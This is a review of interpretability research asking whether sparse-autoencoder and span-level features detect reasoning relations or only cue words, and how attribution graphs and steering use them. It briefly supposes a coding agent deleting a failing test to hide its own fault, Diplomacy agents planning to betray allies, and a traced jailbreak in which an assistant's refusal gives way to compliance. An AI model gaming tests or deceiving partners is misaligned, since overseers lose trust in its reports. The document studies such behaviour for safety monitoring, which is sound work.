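Backtracking and planning are the best-tested examples of properties that span more than one token. They take a sentence or more to carry out, and writers often mark them with the same few words. In reasoning traces, these cues and the behaviour usually appear together, so a feature's strongest examples can't show which of the two it follows. *Beyond Token Scale* illustrates the difference with two sentences. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without any of the usual cues, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue "wait" but no backtracking. A feature that detects backtracking should be active on the first sentence and inactive on the second.

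### Why a sparse code may keep the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity itself favours the cue. They write an activation from a reasoning trace as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It spreads evenly over $n$ other directions, and its squared length averages 1. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains every one of them, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

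As in the earlier calculation for spurious localization, a penalty with weight $\lambda$ cuts every amount by up to $\lambda/2$, which leaves the cue with a strength of $\max(0,\,a-\lambda/2)$. For the rest of the code, $z_g$, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_g\|_2^2\;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows.

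Suppose $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the cue and the rest start out equally large. The cue's strength falls to 0.75, which leaves 56% of its squared size. If $g$ covers 4 directions, the typical amount along each is 0.5, and the code keeps about 42% of the squared size of $g$. If $g$ covers 100 directions, the typical amount is 0.1, below the cut of 0.25, and the code keeps only about 0.2%. TopK has a similar effect. With 20 active features and 1,000 directions, the code can keep at most 34% of the squared size of $g$ on average.

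The argument assumes that $g$ averages to zero, meaning that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If every case of abandoning a plan also shared a direction separate from the cue, the dictionary could keep that direction as easily as the cue. Only experiments can show whether such a direction exists, and Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for theirs.

### Inserting cues and paraphrasing them away

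Ma and colleagues first looked for "reasoning features" in the usual way, by comparing reasoning with other text. They ran published per-token SAEs for six open models over reasoning traces and web text from the Pile, both cut into 64-token pieces. One set of traces came from hard mathematics problems and the other from general questions. They took each feature's maximum activation over a piece and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the reasoning and web-text averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The top 100 features in each setting became the candidates.

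They then found the tokens and short phrases at which each candidate was most active in the traces, and inserted a few of them into the web text. One method put three tokens at the start, and another put a three-token phrase at a random point. The researchers classified each feature by the largest rise that any method produced, counting a $d$ of at least 0.8 as a large effect and a $d$ below 0.2 as negligible.

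Features that did not respond clearly to inserted tokens went on to a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro studied a feature's strongest examples and guessed what pattern it detects. It then wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the strongest reasoning examples. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if its activation reached half the highest activation among the original examples, and a paraphrase did if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three texts of each kind that counted against the feature.

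The table adds up the settings for each model. The researchers sampled at most 20 features per setting for the harder test.

| Model | Candidates | Large effect from inserted tokens | Smaller effect | No clear effect | Given the harder test | Judged to track reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 600 | 224 | 178 | 198 | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 600 | 319 | 179 | 102 | 91 | 0 |
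| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 71 | 65 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 63 | 87 | 50 | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 178 | 12 | 67 | 99 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 200 | 3 | 96 | 101 | 40 | 0 |

The main results come from the first three models, where none of 248 features passed. None of the 117 features from the other three models passed either, nor did nine more that the researchers found by ranking candidates differently. Many of the features responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal openings such as "The problem asks".

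The effect of inserted tokens varies widely between models. On Gemma-2-2B, inserted tokens had a large effect on only 3 of 200 candidates, so a simple search for trigger words would have missed most of the problem there.

The selection method limits what a count of zero can show. The ranking compares averages over all pieces, so it favours features that are active throughout reasoning text, such as those for style and vocabulary. A feature that was active only when a writer abandons an approach would be inactive on most 64-token pieces of a trace, so its average would differ little from its average on web text and it might never reach the top 100. Ma and colleagues restrict their conclusion to features chosen by such comparisons. They also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may respond to both a cue and the behaviour.

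The harder test also searches for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a feature is wrong. Ten rounds of deliberate attack might defeat a useful detector too. A positive control, such as a classifier known to recognise backtracking in varied wording, would show whether any detector can pass. Gemini also made the final judgment on counterexamples it had written, so independent judges would make the result more reliable.

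### Changing the wording of whole passages

All of these SAEs encode single tokens. A dictionary trained on averages over many tokens might depend less on cue words, because averaging dilutes a single "wait" but preserves a direction present throughout a change of plan. *Beyond Token Scale* tests this on its own dictionaries, all trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a separate language model, wrote 500 passages for each of five relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction from examples. Each passage was meant to be about 280 to 420 words long, with the relation extending over at least two 128-token chunks. The researchers used 400 passages per relation to find features and held back the other 100.

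For each relation, they chose the feature in each dictionary with the largest gap between how often it was active on that relation and its highest rate on any other relation or on Pile text. They then confirmed the choice on separate passages. They set each feature's cutoff so that at most 5% of 208 Pile documents exceeded it, which allows ten false alarms. They fixed the features and cutoffs before seeing the test passages. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, so if they had chosen afterward, some feature would probably have fitted those passages by luck.

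DeepSeek then rewrote each held-out passage in two ways. The cue-free version kept the relation and the broad topic but used new sentences and new characters or objects. It left out the usual cue words, their variants, and the words that had most activated the token-level features. The cue-only version kept the topic, the setting and those activating words, but described different events that lacked the relation.

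On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall, averaged over the five relations. On the cue-free backtracking passages, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66%, while the token-level features from the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs each detected under 5%. The cutoffs allow a false alarm rate of up to 5% on ordinary Pile documents, so false alarms alone could account for the token-level detections.

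High recall on cue-free passages doesn't by itself show that a feature detects reasoning, because a feature that was active on any story with characters and decisions would also find most of them. The cutoff partly guards against this, but Pile documents differ from these generated passages in many ways besides reasoning. The cue-only versions are a closer comparison because they keep the originals' topic and setting and come from the same writer.

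A combined score averages a feature's recall on cue-free passages with the share of cue-only passages on which it correctly stays inactive. A feature that is always active or never active scores 50%. Over the five relations, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. The Temporal SAE's features were therefore active on cue-only passages 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones, so they responded mostly to the cue words. Joint-Chunk, which combines reconstruction with predicting a neighbouring chunk, scored 59.2% to 64.0% in the three versions that give prediction more weight. This is better than always or never activating, but far from reliable detection of reasoning relations.

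The rewrites also test the token-level features more stringently than Mean-Chunk. DeepSeek had a list of words that activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, so it could deliberately remove or keep those words, but it had no such list for the chunk-level features. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature might respond to any passage in which someone meets an obstacle, even if they carry on with the same plan. An equally stringent test would involve looking for such a pattern in the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writing counterexamples to it, as Ma and colleagues did for individual per-token features.

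The researchers defend the word list on practical grounds. Someone searching a collection for examples of backtracking wants to find those without "wait", and a feature that misses them is of little use. This justifies measuring cue-free recall, but it doesn't show that Mean-Chunk's feature would do well on a test aimed at its own weaknesses. The temporal crosscoders' higher backtracking scores, described earlier, need the same checks.

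Qwen is also used only as a reader model here. A feature can detect that a character has turned back and still play no role when Qwen itself abandons a line of reasoning.

### How the scoring affects the comparison

The main test scores a document by its highest-scoring token for the token-level SAEs and by its highest-scoring chunk for the others. In a 512-token passage, a token-level feature has 512 chances to exceed its cutoff, and a chunk-level feature has four. The extra chances make a brief cue easier to find, but they also allow more false positives in background documents. This raises the cutoff, which can hide weaker signs of the relation. Scoring by the maximum could therefore favour either kind of dictionary.

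To check, the researchers pooled the token-level features' activations within 128-token chunks, took the highest chunk score, and set new cutoffs on the same Pile documents. BatchTopK's recall on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of cue-only passages it correctly left unflagged rose by 24 points.

The Temporal SAE's rates changed by five points or less. Even with that change, its recall on cue-free backtracking would be below 10%, so the scoring rule does not explain the gap between it and Mean-Chunk. However, this check reused the features the researchers had chosen under the original scoring, and another feature in the same dictionary might have done better with pooled scores.

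The choice of a single feature also matters. The researchers selected features on passages that often contained cues, so a token-level feature that worked without cues could have been passed over for one that worked better with them. The two token-level dictionaries may therefore contain a backtracking detector that works without cues, even though this selection method didn't find one.

### Sorting sentences by their role

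*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares reasoning sentences with one another instead of with ordinary text. The researchers collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces for 12,102 questions in MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained TopK SAEs that allow three active features per sentence. The study covers nine reasoning models, and its final dictionaries have only 5 to 15 features each. A language model named each category after reading its 100 strongest sentences and 100 random ones.

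Such a small dictionary can't give every phrase its own feature, but it can still group sentences by common openings, notation or subject. The quality measures don't distinguish these groupings from groupings by the sentence's role. In one measure, a language model sorts sentences using the category's description and is told to ignore the topic and consider what the sentence does. A high score means the description fits the sentences, but it doesn't show what activates the feature.

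A check with a human annotator suggests this distinction matters. The annotator named 15 categories from the raw examples without seeing the language model's names. Eight pairs of names matched exactly, six matched partly, and one disagreed. Where the names differed, the annotator tended to describe subject matter and the language model a mental operation. For one category, the annotator wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the language model "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers prefer the language model's names because they capture the reasoning function. But they had prompted the model to name a cognitive function, so it would probably have supplied one even for a category based on subject matter.

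The categories appear stable when training is repeated. Across five runs with different random starting points, 93.3% of the features in a 15-feature dictionary had a match, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. However, the researchers also found that decoder directions within a single dictionary were often nearly parallel, with similarities close to 1. If that also holds for the dictionary they retrained, even mismatched features could pass the 0.7 threshold. Stability also wouldn't show that the features detect reasoning rather than the words that mark it, since a feature for sentences that begin with "Wait" could reappear in every run.

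Steering experiments suggest that the categories are useful for control. The researchers trained a steering vector for each category and applied the vectors to a base model at points where its reasoning counterpart would have chosen a different next token. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, compared with only 20 to 28% when the researchers chose the categories at random.

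This shows that the categories carry information about which vector is needed. However, each vector was trained to make the reasoning model's next token more likely. A vector that mainly makes the base model write "Wait" at the right moment would do well on that objective, and could also improve the answer by leading the base model to check its work. The main experiments do not test the categories on reworded sentences, so they don't show how much the sorting depends on words like "Wait".

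### Directions for reflection and backtracking

In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one activation per step, taken at the line break between steps, instead of an average. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's traces for 500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or something else. The features most active on reflection and backtracking had decoder directions that clustered together, although the two groups overlapped.

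To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions specific to reflection and edited the model's activations along that average at the end of each step. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the count of reflection steps was 90.5 without an edit, 58.6 with the strongest suppression and 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The directions came from mathematics, but they also changed the count on graduate-level science questions, from 53.2 without an edit to 45.4 with suppression and 62.8 with amplification.

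These effects are consistent, and the change of subject makes it unlikely that the direction represents mathematical content. But the researchers edited activations at the model's final layer. After that layer, the model uses the activation only to choose the next token, so an edit at the end of a step can directly change only the first token of the next step. Making "Wait" more likely there would be enough to increase reflection, because the model tends to reflect after writing that word. The direction may therefore encode only a preference for certain opening words, not whether earlier steps need checking.

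In another experiment with a similar result, Zhang and colleagues searched for directions that make the model more certain of its next token. Pushing the model's activations along these directions made it start fewer steps with "Wait" and "Alternatively". On the AIME problems, reflection fell from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9, but accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a drop of one problem out of 30. Much of the lost reflection may have been repetition that didn't affect the answer. With so few problems, the experiment can't rule out a modest loss of useful checking.

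The intervention and the transfer to other subjects are strengths of this study, but its main experiments do not control for surface cues. The steps GPT-5 labelled still contained words such as "Wait", and the edits affect behaviour by influencing the model's choice of such words. Repeating the edits at a middle layer, with cue words blocked from the output, would show whether the directions affect behaviour in any other way.

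### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

The same difficulty arises when researchers use features to compare a model before and after training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses Temporal SAEs to study how the difficulty of training problems affects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

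Temporal SAEs have no built-in control for surface cues, and in the test with rewritten passages their features responded much more to activating words than to relations. If a model trained on hard problems writes longer traces with more "wait" and "let me check", features for those expressions will become more active whether or not the model reasons differently. Researchers could separate changes in wording from changes in reasoning by rewriting traces from before and after training in the same style and comparing the features again.

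### What a convincing test needs

The necessary methods already exist, but none of these studies applies all of them to the same span feature. The paraphrases should come from a writer who doesn't know which feature is being tested, and independent readers should confirm that the reasoning is unchanged. Results should include the share of paraphrases that the feature still detects, because a few successful attacks show only that a feature can fail, not whether it is reliable enough to use.

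Cue-only controls, which keep the cue but remove the reasoning, need to fit each dictionary. The cue may be a word for a per-token feature, or a plot, tone or layout for a chunk feature. A classifier based on word counts and a probe on raw activations should be tested on the same texts, because a feature that performs worse than both adds little as a detector.

A test in a new domain should change the writer as well as the subject. If a feature comes from mathematics traces, a stronger test would use debugging notes or medical case discussions written by people, which contain changes of plan but lack the habits of any one model. The passages in *Beyond Token Scale* cover many subjects, but the same model wrote the examples used to choose the features, the test passages, and both sets of rewrites.

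Showing that a feature takes part in a model's reasoning, and doesn't just recognise reasoning in text, requires an intervention. The intervention must test for an effect more specific than a change in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues amplified one of their top features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, accuracy on the science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. A strong push along any of many directions can disrupt a model, so a drop like this is weak evidence about what the feature represents. For backtracking, a better experiment would give the model a partly finished solution containing an error, block the usual cue words, and measure whether amplifying the feature makes the model abandon the faulty step. Amplifying it on a correct solution should not have the same effect. If the model abandons correct and faulty steps equally often, the feature makes it change course, but there is no evidence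 that the feature tracks whether a change is needed.

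## Tracing and changing behaviour with span features

Researchers calculate the average activation of a turn after the model has run. The model itself does not compute this average, and its later layers use the activations of individual tokens. A span feature could therefore summarise a reply well without helping to produce it. It could also match a direction that is present at many tokens and that later layers use.

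The difference matters because of how safety researchers use features. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, an Anthropic note by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes the usual routine. Researchers find transcripts with concerning behaviour, identify the important features in them, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs that help explain the behaviour.

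### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is an estimate of which features influenced which others while a model processed one particular text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build theirs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate next tokens, and error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

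$$a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of $s$ changes the pre-activation of $t$, meaning its value before any threshold or selection. If $s$ has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5, the edge has a weight of 2.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the word's first letter, to the output.

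Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so that the incoming edges of each feature add up to its pre-activation. The graph then shows what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Information passes from one turn to a later one only through attention, so fixing the patterns leaves more unexplained in a graph of a conversation.

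Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

### From tokens to turns

Der and colleagues reduce the graph further by giving each feature one node per turn and layer. They trained turn-averaged, per-token and nested SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and built the graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open software library. Let feature $A$ belong to a source turn of $n_A$ tokens, and feature $B$ to a target turn of $n_B$ tokens at a later layer. The edge weight is

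$$W_{A\to B}=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{t}\alpha_{A,t}\left(\hat d_A\cdot g_t\right),\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{s}\left(\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\hat d_B .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the source turn, $y_s$ is the activation at token $s$ of the target turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, and the two $\hat d$ are decoder directions of length one. The product $\hat d_A\cdot g_t$ estimates how much a small push along $A$ at one token would change the average pre-activation of $B$. The formula multiplies this by the strength of $A$ at that token, then averages over the source turn. (As printed, it uses the decoder direction of $B$, although the encoder is what computes a pre-activation. The two directions need not be the same.)

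The SAEs differ only in $\alpha$. A per-token or nested SAE gives each token its own strength, while a turn-averaged SAE gives the whole turn a single strength. Suppose a source turn has two tokens, and a push along $A$ would change $B$ by 0.1 at the first token and 0.5 at the second. If a per-token feature has strengths of 4 and 0, the edge weight is $(4\times0.1+0\times0.5)/2=0.2$. If a turn-averaged feature has a strength of 2 throughout, the weight is $(2\times0.1+2\times0.5)/2=0.6$. Most of the 0.6 comes from the second token, where the per-token feature was inactive.

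For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, and four layers with 128 features each, a turn-level graph has about 5,000 candidate nodes. A graph with separate nodes at every token has 128,000. The ratio is the average number of tokens per turn, which is only 25 here, so longer turns would reduce the node count by a larger factor. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so the turn-level graph would have about 600 times fewer possible edges.

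Much of this saving doesn't depend on training SAEs on averages. Der and colleagues also merge the per-token and nested features into one node per turn for their comparisons.

### Finding the relevant paragraph of a system prompt

The first case study uses a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. Claude wrote 12 paragraphs with separate instructions, and eight questions that each called for one of them. For each question, the researchers calculated the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's total edge weight, then subtracted that paragraph's share for a neutral request.

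| Question | Share with neutral request, turn-averaged | Increase, turn-averaged | Increase, per-token | Increase, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant is called and who made it | 20.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A message expressing hopelessness | 6.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | 6.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A recipe for pasta carbonara | 9.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fish found near coral reefs | 13.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

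The increases are in percentage points. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions with all three SAEs. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight rises out of eight would have a 1 in 256 chance, so the graphs probably reflect the connection.

But the shifts are small. With the multiplication question, the paragraph on mathematics reaches 7.0%, which is below the 8.3% an equal split would give each paragraph, so that graph alone gives no reason to pick it out. Edge weights can also be negative, and the formula sums them with their signs, so these figures aren't strictly shares.

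The three SAEs give nearly the same results, so the study doesn't show an advantage to training on averages. Locating the relevant text may not require a dictionary. *Tokengeist* (2026) scores how much each earlier token influenced a chosen stretch of output, combines the scores by sentence, and gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence. A long turn can then score highly because of one crucial sentence, whose influence averaging would dilute. These scores identify which turn mattered, but a feature graph also suggests what about that turn mattered.

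### From refusal to repetition in 14 turns

Der and colleagues try to provide such an explanation in their second case study. They chose a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the assistant first refuses, then complies, and finally produces degenerate, repetitive text. Pruning reduced the turn-averaged graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The researchers then followed strong edges backwards by hand from the repetitive reply, grouping features with similar labels.

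In the resulting chain, features for AI safety disclaimers at layer 6 and for nuclear weapons at layer 11 lead to one for "Jailbreak prompts attempting to override AI safety rules" at layer 16, which leads to one for repetitive or looping text at layer 21. Tracing the repetition with per-token features instead led to features for chemical compound names and JSON, a data format. The per-token dictionary had no specific feature for adversarial prompts.

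Der and colleagues present the chain as an explanation of why the model produced the repetitive text. However, Qwen is only the reader model for this data set and didn't write the reply. At most, the graph explains how Qwen came to represent the last reply as repetitive, given everything before it. The reply's own words may be enough to produce that representation. If the layer-21 feature were just as active when the same looping text followed a harmless conversation, the jailbreak feature would explain little of its activity.

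A person choosing among 1,300 nodes would look for a chain that makes sense. The contrast with JSON and chemical names shows that the turn-averaged graph is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the repetition depends on the jailbreak feature, since an uninterpretable path can still be correct.

### Checking edges against interventions

Der and colleagues tested edges on 100 held-out conversations of each of three lengths (two, four and six turns). They selected the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. For each edge, they added a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of the source turn and measured the change in the target feature's pre-activation. With three SAEs, this came to 36,000 interventions.

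The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge at least 95% of the time in every graph. The size of the change matched the edge weight less closely. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation between edge weight and measured effect, nested features had the highest linear correlation, and turn-averaged features had the lowest of both. The correlations fell as conversations got longer, and all the conversations tested were shorter than 14 turns.

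Part of the disagreement comes from the test, because an edge weight includes the strength of the source feature, while every intervention adds the same amount. Suppose a feature with a strength of 5 changes its target by 0.1 per unit, and another with a strength of 1 changes its target by 0.3 per unit. Their edge weights are 0.5 and 0.3, but in turns of equal length the second would have three times the measured effect of the first. Even perfect edge weights would therefore correlate imperfectly with the measured effects. Removing the amount of each feature that was present would more closely match what the weights measure.

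The target measure also leaves out the step where the SAE selects its active features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of published TopK SAEs on small Pythia models and found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts no change for a feature that enters.

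To correct for this, Li adds the predicted change to every feature and applies the TopK rule again. For one pair of SAEs, this cut the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But when Li decoded the predicted strengths back into the model, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change. The combined change from features entering and leaving the selection was larger than the model's actual change. Some of the changes in features after an intervention therefore come from the dictionary's selection rule and not the model's computation. Li studied only per-token SAEs, but the threshold in a BatchTopK SAE can cause the same kind of jump.

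### Readable graphs and faithful ones

Two further scores describe the whole graph. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass only through features. On 300 conversations, the nested SAE scored highest on both, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE, at every conversation length.

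In the earlier tests of how completely a list of features describes a reply, the order was almost the reverse, with turn-averaged features first and nested features last. Averaging removes token-level detail that would clutter a description but that later layers still use. In the graph, this detail ends up in the error terms, which have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace it further back.

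The nested SAE's lead suggests that a turn-level graph doesn't have to lose so much of the computation. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the graph shows the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues note that their own simplified model, once they add the error terms, reproduces the original's outputs exactly on the prompt under study but may still respond differently when someone changes a feature. Completeness and replacement scores also rose with conversation length while the correlations with interventions fell, so these scores aren't a substitute for running the model.

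### Graphs fitted to pooled features

Another way to build a graph is to fit it to features from many texts, without tracing anything through the model. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, averaged GPT-2 Medium's layer-12 activations over each prompt. They trained a TopK SAE with 256 features and $k=13$ on 300 questions from each of three reasoning data sets. For each data set, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted weights $W$ that predict each feature from the others,

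$$C\approx CW,$$

where each row of $C$ holds one prompt's feature strengths. A penalty discourages loops, so the arrows run in a consistent order. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 edges.

To test a graph, the researchers set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. They divided the change for a feature with many outgoing edges by the change for a randomly chosen feature, and capped the ratio at 10. The ratio averaged 5.65 for features chosen with their graphs, 3.38 for those chosen by how much their strength varied, 2.48 for those chosen by strength, and 1.03 for those chosen at random.

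These interventions never touch GPT-2. The researchers set the feature to zero in $C$ and recalculate $CW$. For feature $i$ and a target $j$, the total change over all prompts is

$$|W_{ij}|\sum_n C_{ni},$$

the size of the fitted weight times the feature's total strength. The score therefore measures properties of the fitted equations, and it would come out the same if GPT-2 made no use of the features at all.

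The comparison also inflates the ratio. Many random features have no outgoing edges, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its cap of 10. If 45% of comparisons scored 10 for this reason and the rest averaged 2, the overall score would be 5.6. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest drawing random features only from those with outgoing edges. They call the reported score a lower bound because of the cap, but this fix would probably lower the score.

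Averaging over the prompt causes a deeper problem. All the features come from one vector at one layer, so an arrow from one to another can represent only a pattern of co-occurrence across questions, not a step that GPT-2 took over time. The researchers also used the same 300 questions for fitting and testing, and they note that their features may reflect the format of each data set. Der and colleagues' edges are better evidence because they come from the model's gradients and were compared with changes in the running model.

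### Steering with a span feature

Steering tests whether a feature's direction can change what a model writes. With a feature $f$ and a strength $\gamma$, researchers replace each activation with

$$x_t+\gamma\,\frac{d_f}{\|d_f\|_2}.$$

Adding the same vector at every position raises the average along that direction by exactly $\gamma$, so the intervention fits a feature trained on averages. It is less natural for a feature that is normally active at a few tokens. In an example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), steering strongly with a feature that responds to "_primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it kept continuing the phrase "primary school". *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) also reports that constant steering often produces repeated single words, and proposes weakening the steering from token to token.

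*Beyond Token Scale* compares steering across its dictionaries, using 1,000 features from each. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B-Base a 192-token prompt and let it write up to 32 more tokens, with and without the added direction at layer 21. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. If none of these changed the output, they tried 15, 20, 30 and 50 until one did. DeepSeek V4 Flash then rated how far the text had moved towards the feature's label ($C$) and how well it had stayed coherent ($H$), both from 0 to 100. The score is

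$$C\left(0.7+0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right).$$

Unchanged text has $C=50$ and $H=100$, which gives a neutral score of 50. The researchers took each feature's highest score across all strengths, then averaged these scores over the 1,000 features. Mean-Chunk had the highest average.

Keeping only the score at the best strength raises scores even when steering does nothing useful. If chance alone made a feature equally likely to score 45, 50 or 55 at each of the five strengths, its best score would average about 54. The rule also hides steering in the wrong direction, because a feature that pushes text away from its label still scores 50 if the weakest strength leaves the output unchanged. All the dictionaries benefit, but those with more variable scores benefit most. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would remove this advantage, and random directions would give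 a better baseline than 50.

The formula also penalises incoherence only lightly. Unusable text that unmistakably expresses the concept would score 70, slightly more than the 69.4 for mildly damaged text that clearly moves towards the concept.

The labels also affect the scores. The labelling prompt rules out trigger words, so a per-token feature could steer reliably towards a particular word and still score poorly. A clear label doesn't guarantee good steering either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found almost no correlation between interpretability and steering performance among the features it selected as most effective for steering.

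### When the model itself uses a feature

If adding a direction changes the model's behaviour as intended, that shows later layers respond to the direction. The model may still rarely produce that direction itself, or may produce it without relying on it. Averaging over tokens makes this more likely. Suppose half of a turn's tokens contain a direction for apology and the other half contain one for refusal. A dictionary trained on averages could combine the two into one feature, and adding that feature at every token might well produce apologetic refusals, even though no token in the original turn contained both directions.

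To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers need to remove the feature from texts where it is naturally active and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The chunk-level comparison only adds directions. Luo and colleagues come closer to this test with the replayed agent records described at the start, but they test Gemma's answers as a monitor, not the agents' behaviour.

It is harder to tell when a refusal was determined. A span feature has one strength for the entire span, and the usual intervention makes the same change at every position, so neither shows whether the refusal was determined before the first word of the reply or halfway through. To investigate this, researchers could remove the feature's direction from the user's message alone, then from the first few tokens of the reply, then from the rest, and see which removal prevents the refusal.

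## Strategy and intent across conversations and agent runs

A strategy can last for a whole agent run without appearing in the text. A coding agent that deletes a failing test may have judged the test out of date, or it may be hiding a fault in its own code, and the command would be the same. Safety researchers would like a feature that distinguishes these cases. Der and colleagues describe their turn-averaged features as capturing topic, behavioural properties and style. Strategy is distinct from all three, though it often occurs with them. A feature can also seem to represent strategy because it tracks the agent's role, such as an instruction to play a ruthless general, or the outcome, such as whether the run succeeded.

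### Four tests

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control rival powers and negotiate before they move. Suppose France offers Germany a pact to keep both armies out of Burgundy, then attacks through Burgundy two turns later. A feature for France's intent to betray Germany should pass four tests.

| Test | What the feature should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Respond to other planned betrayals, in other words and other games | It follows wording or topic |
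| Timing | Be active when France makes the offer, before the attack | It records the act or its result |
| Motive | Be active for this offer and inactive for an identical offer that France means to keep | It follows the behaviour, whatever the reason |
| Intervention | Make the attack less likely when removed, and leave the rest of France's play intact | It accompanies the plan without affecting it |

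A reader model can pass the motive test only if the record reveals the motive, for example in private notes. If the records of an honest France and a treacherous one are identical up to the offer, the reader model's activations are identical too, so no feature computed from them can separate the two. The agents' own activations could still differ if the agents have different weights or different hidden instructions.

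### Extracting features from Diplomacy games

Yan and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of a language agent. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for gaining supply centres, the territories that players compete for. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases. The two training runs each had 25 batches of 128 games, for a total of 6,400 games across both runs. The agent improved in only one run, and the main analysis uses 900 games from that run.

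The features come from a reader model, Gemma 3 27B, and a published per-token SAE with about 262,000 features. A game record has about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers cut it into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens and kept up to the 100 strongest features at each token. They then discarded every activation outside the agent's own output, including those on the system prompt, the game's updates and the results of tool calls. This reduces the influence of the surrounding text but doesn't eliminate it, because Gemma still processed that text and attention can carry information from it into the activations at the agent's tokens.

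Next, they pooled each feature over a whole game in four ways (active anywhere, maximum, mean and sum) and correlated the results with the batch number, using two kinds of correlation. A strong correlation means the feature became more or less common as training went on. Many things change during training besides strategy, and the most strongly correlated features included ones for foreign languages and garbled text.

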